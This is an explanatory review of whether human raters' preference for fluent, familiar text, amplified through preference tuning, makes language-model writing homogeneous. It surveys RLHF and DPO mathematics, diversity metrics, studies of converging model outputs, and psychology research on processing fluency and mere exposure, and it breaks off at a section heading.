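# Fluency and familiarity bias in aesthetic judgement as a cause of homogenized model writing

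## How preferences train a model and how sameness is measured

Language models tend to write alike. When a user asks one model the same open question many times, the answers resemble one another, and models from competing companies often give similar answers too. Researchers call this homogenization. They use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many others would be acceptable. One proposed cause is human taste. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in, and developers train models on people's judgements of which of two texts is better.

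In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the dominant group of answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models, mostly more recent ones, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and about four in five answers included a river. The river is a fine metaphor, and goes back at least to Heraclitus, but we need to explain why the models only occasionally compare time to other things, such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle.

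The explanation from taste has four steps. People like text that is familiar and easy to read. Raters share this preference, so when two answers are equally good, they more often choose the more conventional one. A reward model, which is trained to predict the raters' choices, learns the same preference. Optimization then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, which turns a slight preference among raters into pronounced sameness in the output. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets out this explanation and calls the raters' preference typicality bias. Each step is a separate claim with its own evidence, and the explanation fails if any step is false. For example, people might well enjoy familiar things in general but judge a chatbot's answer on other grounds.

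Familiarity bias has two rival explanations. One is that the training data and objectives make model writing more uniform, whatever the raters' taste. The other is that raters do choose predictable prose, but because it is better. All three explanations can be partly true. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say typicality bias worsens the algorithmic causes of mode collapse. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much each cause contributes.

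### From text prediction to preference tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one of them. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can continue almost any document, but that is a different task from doing what a user asks, so developers add further stages of training.

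Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. The method became standard with InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors worked on it, and the SFT set held some 13,000 prompts. Current sets are far larger, and other models write many of the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) covers Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the data and the intermediate versions. Its Instruct line was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples, including some from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

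Raters don't compare answers during SFT, so sameness that first appears at this stage cannot come directly from their comparisons. It could still come from them indirectly, because the models that wrote the SFT examples had already been through preference tuning.

Taste can enter a model's training openly during preference tuning, when the model writes several answers to one prompt and a rater says which is better. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded multiple pairwise comparisons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human raters toward language models as judges, which are cheaper and easier to scale. Such a judge may have acquired its preferences indirectly from human ratings, or it may have biases that no human rater shares.

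To learn from such choices, a developer needs a rule that connects them to a score. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a number r, its reward, and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so A should win 7.39 / 10.11 of the comparisons, or 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0.2 gives 55%. If raters mildly prefer familiar wording, the effect would look like this last case. Nobody could see it in a single choice, but a model fitted to tens of thousands of choices could recover it.

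The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy; Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula also includes only which response won, not why, so response A's reward goes up in the same way whether it wins because it is more accurate or because it reads more smoothly.

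The last step trains the language model to earn reward without straying too far from where it started. The objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from it. It is computed by sampling answers from the tuned model, dividing each answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio. The result is zero if the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the tuned model puts more weight on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference and leaves it less room to increase reward.

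*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, which shows how much this matters. The best possible tuned model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The two answers above differ in reward by 1. Suppose the reference model gives them equal probability. If β is 1, then of these two answers the tuned model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. If β is 0.1, A is about 22,000 times as likely as B, even though raters prefer A only 73% of the time.

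Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to stop the model from over-optimizing the reward model, which means finding answers that score well only because the reward model is inaccurate on them. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the penalty should also maintain diversity and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. Any such protection depends heavily on β, as the arithmetic shows.

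Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), runs the exact solution backwards. If the tuned model's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the probabilities. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels, leaving

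P(A beats B) = σ( β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. With this loss, the developer can fit the language model directly to the raters' choices. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the model has the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss still includes the KL constraint, through the reference model. If the explanation from taste is right, a model trained with DPO would have to learn the raters' leaning straight from the comparisons, because there is no reward model to learn it first.

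Some recent training uses no preferences. In the final stage of Olmo 3's training, a program checks the model's answers, for example by testing whether a mathematical result is correct. The training method, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues report that this stage also uses no KL penalty. Any narrowing during this stage must therefore come from something other than raters' taste.

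### Log-likelihood, surprisal and typicality

To test for typicality bias, researchers need to measure how conventional a text is. They use the probability that a base model assigns to the text, because a model trained to predict a very large body of text should assign high probability to conventional wording.

Consider two sentences that begin with "Time": "Time is a river" and "Time is a glacier". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of a token given everything before it, so a predictable token has low surprisal. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

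| Next token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| a | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| river | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| glacier (in place of river) | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, which is the total surprisal with a minus sign. It is −5.52 for the river sentence and −10.13 for the glacier sentence. Because longer texts have more total surprisal, typicality is the average log-likelihood per token, which is −1.84 for the river sentence and −3.38 for the glacier sentence. The river sentence is more typical because its average is closer to zero. Raters would show typicality bias if they thought the two metaphors equally good but still chose the river more often.

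A base model's probabilities reflect how often people have written something similar, and they may only loosely match a given reader's sense of ease, which psychologists call processing fluency. Zhang and colleagues call log-likelihood a "tractable proxy" for the bias they have in mind. The score is also an average over tokens, so replacing "river" with "glacier" shifts the score of a three-token continuation by about 1.5, but would shift that of a 200-token answer by little more than 0.02 if the rest of the text kept its probabilities. A long answer can therefore have an original idea at its center and still count as highly typical.

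### Measuring variety

Variety is a property of a set of answers, and the simplest way to measure it is to sort the answers by idea and calculate each idea's share. If 80% of metaphors use a river, 10% a thief and 10% a weaver, the set contains three ideas but is less varied than if the three were equally common. The effective number of ideas accounts for this unevenness. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread, and here it is 1.9. A person or machine has to sort the answers, and someone has to decide whether a stream counts as a river.

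Most studies avoid the sorting by using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The average distance between all pairs of answers to a prompt measures their semantic variety, where 0 means the answers are indistinguishable.

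A similarity score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea, because a shared topic, length and tone account for much of a high score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, which they treat as the main threshold for convergence in Jiang and colleagues' work. The measure is more reliable for comparing two models on the same prompts with the same embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues add that nobody has validated any measure of semantic sameness at the scale at which researchers now make claims about it.

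The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. One puts the similarities between all K answers in a table, divides every entry by K, and computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which replace the shares used above. The exponential of that entropy is 1 if all answers are identical and K if every pair has a similarity of 0. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 count as about 1.5 outputs. The Vendi score and the average cosine distance can be expected to agree when they use the same embeddings, as they do in the Olmo 3 study, and Karouzos and colleagues warn against reading this agreement as independent confirmation.

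Counts of distinct word sequences, or n-grams, measure only wording. The Olmo 3 study uses expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which is the number of different sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers, divided by the number expected from random draws. The division adjusts for length, since longer texts contain more distinct sequences by chance.

Sentences with different wording can express the same idea, and sentences with similar wording can express different ones. "Time is a river" and "Time flows like a stream" contain seven word pairs, all different, but express the same idea. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six word pairs, only four of them different, but their ideas have little in common. A count of distinct word pairs would rank the first set as more varied, while a reader would rank the second as more varied.

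The same thing happens in real output. Karouzos and colleagues had models write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts and compared the Olmo 3 base model with the finished Think model, which was trained to reason before it answers. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only word sequences would therefore suggest that training made the stories more varied. The researchers also used a classifier that estimates whether one passage implies or contradicts another, and by its scores the finished model's stories still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The classifier was trained on single sentences, and the researchers applied it to stories by matching sentences by position, so it is a rough measure for fiction. Even so, stories with similar embeddings may differ in what happens in them.

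## Evidence that preference-tuned writing is alike

Homogenization refers to three different findings. A single model may give a user who asks again the same idea in slightly different words. Models from different companies may produce similar writing, so switching to a competitor doesn't help. And people who write with a model's help may come to write like one another. Any of these could be true without the others. If each model kept producing its own metaphor for time, a user could still get variety by asking several models. If writers treated a model's suggestions as a rough starting point, their finished work might stay as varied as before.

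### Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues looked for repetition among each model's answers and for similarity between different models' answers. They took 37,426 short English queries to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They used GPT-4o to sort the queries and found 26,070 that allowed many good answers, a set they named Infinity-Chat. About 58% of its queries ask for creative content and 15.2% ask for ideas (a query can belong to several categories). For the experiments, they chose 100 queries and collected 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail.

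Sampling settings affect how much variety a model can show. Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They also used top-p sampling at 0.9, so at each step the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This removes the least likely tokens, including some unusual words, although they describe the settings as highly random.

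The researchers then measured similarity with embeddings. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. They also sampled answers at a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method whose inventors claimed it increases diversity. Even then, 81% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both come from one developer. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each query and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average.

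The best-known result concerns metaphors about time. The researchers reduced the answers' embeddings to two dimensions, plotted them, and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as writing that the answers "form just two primary clusters". In another version of the paper, the researchers write more cautiously of two visually prominent regions in the plot.

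### The re-analysis

To check the two-cluster claim, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics, including time, and collected 50 answers from each model on each topic. They also tested the claim on some of the original data, the answers of 43 open-weight models, which Jiang and colleagues gave them.

A two-dimensional plot can make data look simpler than they are. In the new data, the plot's two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. Three clustering algorithms, each with its own definition of a cluster, found from 4 to 52 groups per topic. That range is too wide to establish the number of groups, but every algorithm found more than two.

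The stronger evidence comes from the text of the metaphors instead of their embeddings. A language model, Claude Fable 5, read all 750 metaphors about time and recorded what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because many answers contain several comparisons. Among the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river and just 3.3% used weaving. One idea therefore dominates, followed by a long tail of rare ones, and the second cluster is mostly an artifact of the plot.

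This correction hardly makes the models look more original. Some of the variety comes from answers that offer several metaphors, and five of the 15 models wrote most of these. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of ideas was only 1.86. However, time is an unusually favorable example for the Hivemind claim, because it was the least varied of the twelve topics by both measures of repetition within a model. Across topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify, which is still a lot for 15 models from three companies.

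The similarity scores need a bigger correction. Between 20% and 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas already exceed 0.8, so Jiang and colleagues' 61.2% is only 1.9 to 3.1 times that baseline. The excess is evidence of convergence, though much weaker than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. It may also be an underestimate, because models wrote the different-idea pairs too, and any style the models share would raise the similarity of those pairs. The count of eight models is harder to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model kept to its own ideas, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows what the count would be for a group of 25 human writers.

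Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. People asked for a metaphor for time might also mostly write about rivers, in which case the models would only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers on three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not report the results as a baseline.

The concentration on a single idea and the repetition within models both hold up in the re-analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model to the same prompt, close to the original figure, even though most of the models they tested are newer. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a Hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

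### Repeated plots

A story gives a writer many more choices than a metaphor does. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of "Give It Up!", a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations, and none resembled this ending. The policeman sends the man down the second street on the left in 50 of them and down the second on the right in 18, and he mentions a bakery in 16. Each continuation is plausible by itself, and a reader would notice the repetition only after reading several.

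To measure this, the researchers cut a story into short segments and scored each one. At every earlier point j in the story, a model writes 20 new continuations from there. GPT-4 then checks how many of them contain an event like the one in segment i, which gives a share p(i, j). The score of the segment is a weighted average over all earlier points:

score(i) = Σ 0.9^j × (−log p(i, j)) / Σ 0.9^j

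An event that appears in half of the continuations contributes 0.69 at that point, and one that appears in only 1 of 20 contributes 3.0. The weights shrink as j grows, so an event lowers the score more if the model produces it from the first few lines than if it produces it only after most of the plot is in place.

Xu and colleagues applied the score to 50 Reddit stories and 50 summaries of television episodes, all written by people, and to versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same starting points. The human texts scored significantly higher. The models also repeated each other. When GPT-4 instead of Llama 3 supplied the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 on the episode summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit stories, while the gap between Llama 3 and the human writers was more than 6 points. The score had a correlation of 0.55 with four people's ratings of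 how surprising each segment was.

Both models are now old. The method also takes its continuations only from models, so a high score for a human story means that models rarely produce its plot, not that other people rarely would. If twenty people continued Kafka's story, they might well send the man to the left too.

### Models compared with human writers

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared human stories with one another and with model stories. They used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. For each prompt, they chose human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. These came in pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that one writer was unlikely to have read the other's story. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1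 Pro, wrote stories for the same prompts.

The annotators read a reference story and two candidates, then chose the candidate whose plot was closer to the reference. When the reference came from a model and the candidates were a human story and a story by a different model, they chose the other model's story 91.1% of the time. When the reference was a human story, they chose a model's story over a second human story 72.7% of the time. The 72.7% figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, so D K and Hatzel also used an automatic method. They had GPT-5 summarize each story's themes, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of the summaries to find the closer candidate. This method matched the annotators' choices 82% of the time.

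In the full collection, when the reference was a model's story, a human candidate was closer to it than a model candidate was in only 9.2% to 16.8% of comparisons. When the reference was a human story, the human candidate was closer in just 30.8% of comparisons, though chance would give 50%. This could happen if human stories are scattered widely around a center and model stories lie near that center, because most human stories would then be closer to the center than to each other. D K and Hatzel accordingly describe the stories of the largest models as a generic average of human ones.

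Two features of the design may exaggerate the difference. The human stories were highly upvoted on Reddit, where voters may favor unexpected treatments of a prompt. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, and it may describe model stories in more uniform terms than human stories. The 91.1% figure comes from people reading the stories, so the summaries don't affect it, but the selection of human stories still could.

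In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) found the same pattern with a different method. The tasks were listing unusual uses for an object, naming ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they split the human responses into two equal groups and embedded them. They counted a response in the first group as covered if some response in the second group was within a set distance of it. They then replaced the second group with the same number of model responses and counted again.

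| Task | Covered by other people | Covered by a model (average of five, temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 89% | 50% |
| Unrelated words | 89% | 55% |
| Fan fiction | 89% | 53% |

The models' responses fell inside the range of human responses at least as often as other people's did. The human responses they missed were mostly at the edges of that range. In the fan fiction, the models tended to cover passages with familiar characters, settings and dialogue, and to miss fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Adding a second or third model increased coverage only a little. Yang and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems.

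Models that write similar stories might share habits of format and phrasing but still have different ideas. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, therefore avoided stories and gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, whose answers are lists of words or short phrases. Individual models scored as well as the people or better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the researchers kept only one model per developer.

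Other comparisons with people give more mixed results. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, while the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The similar distances in meaning may come from the list of topics, because two essays on different topics are far apart whoever writes them. The difference in style is more relevant to an explanation based on ease of reading. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), human vocabulary was the most evenly spread in a sentence-completion task, but Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature surpassed it in a word-association task.

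Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that instruction-tuned models sometimes give more varied answers than people. They calculated how likely two answers to a question are to coincide, and divided the figure for a model by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people. On survey questions, three of four small models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured how similar two solutions are in structure, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did. The evidence that tuned models are narrower than people is strongest for stories and lists of ideas.

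### Change since 2023

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer models from different providers give more similar answers than older ones did. It covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat queries once and listed unusual uses for ten objects. The researchers sorted the models into nine periods by release date and measured the distance between answers from different providers within each period.

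The distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest on the unusual uses task. It fell much less on the Infinity-Chat queries, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Because some providers have many more models than others, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family and period, and the trend was downward every time.

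The larger drop calls for some caution because, for the unusual-uses task, the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses for an object as a single text. If newer models write longer lists or use a more uniform format, the embeddings could move closer together even if the ideas are no more alike. Patel and colleagues recommend repeating the test with limits on length. Still, nothing in the results suggests that competing models are growing apart.

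A taste for the familiar among raters everywhere could make competing companies' models write alike, but so could shared training data or distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Patel and colleagues note that their analysis cannot account for such links between the models.

### People who write with models

The main experiments on human writers are older and used early models. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, compared people who wrote stories alone with people who could use ideas from GPT-4. According to Wenger and Kenett, the stories written with GPT-4's help were more creative but also more similar to one another.

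According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024) compared argumentative essays from three conditions: people working alone, a base model, and the preference-tuned InstructGPT. The loss of variety that Skobelev and colleagues cite from this experiment occurred in the essays people wrote with InstructGPT. This fits the idea that preference tuning narrows writing, but InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show which stage was responsible.

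Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found in *Homogenization effects of large language models on human creative ideation* that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people who used another creativity tool. Xu and colleagues report that each person's own ideas were as varied as before, and that variety fell only across the group.

In these experiments everyone in the assisted group had the same model, so some resemblance in their writing is unsurprising. A hundred writers who all consulted the same friend might also write alike. The resemblance between models suggests that writers would regain only part of the lost variety by using different ones. To test this inference, researchers could assign different current models to different writers and compare their finished work with that of people who had no help.

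The experiments also show why sameness is easy to miss. An assisted story reads well on its own, and the repetition is visible only to someone who reads many of them. Raters who supply preference data are in much the same position, because they compare a few answers to one prompt and never see what the model tells thousands of other users. A rater who values originality could therefore choose the river metaphor because it is well written, and so could every other rater. Such ratings don't penalize repetition across users, whether or not the raters are biased toward the familiar.

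## Why people like what is easy and familiar

The explanation from taste starts with the claim that people prefer things that are familiar or easy to take in. Psychologists have studied this for decades, but mostly with shapes, faces, pictures and tunes. Before applying their results to chatbot answers, we need to know what the theory predicts, where the evidence is weak, and how much of it concerns words.

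### The fluency theory

*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposed that the more easily people can process an object, the more they enjoy it. The theory assumes that objects differ in how easy they are to process, that ease itself feels good, and that people use this feeling to judge an object unless they have a reason to distrust it. It also assumes that the effect depends on what people expect and what they think caused the feeling, and that it is strongest when the ease is surprising and its source is unknown.

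Processing fluency covers both how easily people make out an object's form and how easily they grasp its meaning. With prose, the typeface might affect how easily people make out the words, while the wording and the order of ideas might affect how easily they understand the text.

Reber and colleagues suggest that easy processing feels good because it goes along with success in recognizing something, and because a familiar thing is unlikely to be harmful. They also cite an experiment in which Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded electrical activity in people's faces as they looked at pictures. Pictures that were easier to process produced more activity around the muscle used for smiling, and no change around the one used for frowning. This happened within three seconds, before the participants had given any opinion.

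People take the pleasure of easy processing to be a quality of the object. Someone who has a cold drink on a hot day knows that the pleasure is in the body, but someone who enjoys a painting experiences the beauty as being in the painting. If raters do the same with text, they will mistake how easy an answer was to read for how good it is.

Reber and colleagues trace several well-known preferences to ease of processing. People like symmetrical patterns, for example, and they detect symmetry fastest around a vertical axis, then a horizontal one, then a diagonal one. When a researcher showed people the same dot patterns in all three orientations, they rated the patterns as looking best with a vertical axis and worst with a diagonal one. The patterns contained the same amount of information in each orientation, so the difference in ratings is hard to explain without ease of processing.

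Reber and Schwarz separated the effect of ease from that of contrast more directly by showing people circles that stood out more or less sharply from the background, for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Contrast affected how people rated the circles at short durations but not at ten seconds, when anyone can make out even a faint circle. This suggests that people like ease, because a liking for contrast itself should have been at least as strong at ten seconds, when they could see the contrast best.

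In another experiment, Winkielman and Fazendeiro kept the pictures the same and changed only what came before them. They showed people a string of letters, asked whether it was a word, and then asked how much they liked the picture that followed. Participants liked a picture most when the word named it ("dog" before a dog), less when the word was related ("key" before a lock), and least when it was unrelated ("snow" before a desk). Of the picture experiments, this one is closest to reading, where each word prepares the reader for some continuations and not others. A word's surprisal depends on the preceding words in the same way.

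Things are also easier to process when they are prototypical, meaning close to the typical member of their category. Studies have found that people prefer prototypical faces, furniture, paintings, dogs and watches. In one study, participants looked at random dot patterns that were all variations on a prototype they were never shown. They later preferred the prototype to other new patterns, and wrongly believed they had seen it before. A sentence might likewise feel familiar to someone who has never read it, if it resembles enough sentences they have read. The probability a base model gives a sentence is a similar measure of typicality for text, because it can be high even if the sentence appears nowhere in the training data.

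Ease also affects judgements unrelated to beauty, such as whether a statement is true. A rater trying to choose the more accurate answer might therefore still favor the one that is easier to read.

### When people prefer complexity

People usually don't like a single note more than a chord, or a single line more than a pattern, even though the note and the line are easier to take in. Reber and colleagues offer several explanations. People can tell that a single line feels easy because it is so simple, so the ease doesn't make them like it more. A complex pattern can also be more meaningful, which makes it easier to understand even if it is harder to see. And people enjoy ease most when they expected difficulty, so a clear explanation of quantum mechanics might please them more than an equally clear explanation of how to boil an egg.

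These answers are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test because it can explain a preference for either object. People could prefer the simple one because it was easier to process, or the complex one because it was easier than they expected. Reber and colleagues accept that researchers have to measure ease separately, since simple objects are not always easier to process. Any test on text has the same problem, because short sentences and common words don't guarantee that a passage is easy to follow.

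Training changes preferences too. People without musical training prefer prototypical chord progressions, but experts do not. This could be because experts find complex music easier than novices do, or because they judge it by standards other than pleasure. Reber and colleagues distinguish pleasure from aesthetic value because a work can have either without the other. Their theory is about pleasure, so it predicts raters' choices only to the extent that they choose the answer they enjoy more. Readers of fiction and poetry may want something else.

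### Mere exposure

Repetition is the most studied source of ease. In 1968, Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like a neutral thing more just from encountering it repeatedly, which he named the mere exposure effect. He thought that people and animals are wary of anything new, and become less wary as they encounter it repeatedly without harm. Reber and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with their account, since ease of processing could be an early clue that something is familiar.

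Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered two decades of studies on the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more after repeated exposure to it. Researchers had found the effect with faces, melodies, nonsense words and ideographs, among other things. It was often stronger for complex things than for simple ones, and it leveled off as exposures accumulated. It occurred even when people didn't remember the earlier exposures.

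Too much repetition can make people like something less. In an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana, liking increased up to nine exposures. After 27, it had increased further if the repetition was inconspicuous but fallen if it was obvious. A later meta-analysis of 268 response curves from 81 articles found that liking typically follows an inverted U, in which each additional exposure increases liking by less than the one before and eventually reduces it. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard.

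The inverted U matters for model writing because raters and users see the same phrase different numbers of times. A rater who sees a pleasant phrase in a few answers may be on the rising part of the curve, while a user who has seen it in hundreds may be well past the peak. Training on the rater's choices could then produce text that users find tiresome, even if they share the rater's taste.

Some experiments also fail to find the effect. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no effect of exposure on how much people liked faces. The researchers wondered whether participants had been reluctant to say they liked or disliked a person from a face alone. Raters have less reason for such reluctance when they compare two metaphors.

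### Good and bad paintings

Most exposure experiments use things that people have no reason to care about. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, instead used famous and less famous works of art. He paired each of 66 works that Gustave Caillebotte had owned or painted with a similar work by the same artist. To estimate how often people had seen the works, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books.

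Cutting then showed the pairs to 166 students, who chose the more frequently published picture 59% of the time. The students said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they were not simply choosing ones they remembered. Their preferences were stronger when the publication counts differed more, with a correlation of 0.54 between preference and the difference in the logarithms of the two counts. A separate group rated how typical each picture was of Impressionism, and those ratings did not predict the preferences at all, although the theory treats prototypicality, like familiarity, as a source of ease.

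Several of Cutting's colleagues objected that publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, so the students may have recognized quality. Cutting tested children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more published picture only 51% of the time, and seemed mostly to like bright colors. The result fits his explanation, but it also fits the view that people learn to judge paintings as they grow up.

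Cutting's last experiment is more convincing, because it changed how often people saw the pictures. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed another class a few slides without comment, each for about two seconds. Over the term, the students saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. They later chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the original class. The share fell in 41 of 50 pairs. The two classes were two years apart and Cutting did not assign students to them at random, but the pictures were the same, so their quality can't explain the drop.

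All of these paintings were good, however. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that tested whether exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages sold widely but whom critics despised. According to the University of Leeds, in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during classes, and a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

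Exposure made people like the Kinkades less. The result for Millais is less clear. The University of Leeds announced that students liked his paintings more after exposure, but Meskin and colleagues say in their own summary only that liking for his paintings did not fall in the same way. They conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. They think repeated viewing helps people see what is wrong with a bad painting.

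Quality may explain the decline, but the experiment compared only two painters, who differ in many other ways. Kinkade's pictures may be simpler, and exposure tends to increase liking less for simple things. The result also may not extend to other bad art. When Meskin and colleagues were choosing pictures for a follow-up, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan but dropped him because they came to like his work more as they saw more of it, and they reasoned that bad art should have become less appealing. If researchers exclude any bad painting that people come to like, their later experiments are unlikely to find that exposure makes people like bad paintings.

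A preference for the more typical of two texts is a bias only if the texts are equally good. Cutting's lectures come close to meeting that condition, because exposure changed people's choices between the same pictures. His library counts don't, because quality could have influenced both the counts and the choices. The Kinkade result also shows that familiarity doesn't raise people's liking for everything by the same amount. A study of raters therefore can't establish bias just by showing that they choose conventional text more often. It has to hold quality constant, and it may find that the preference is different for good and bad writing.

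### Discounting

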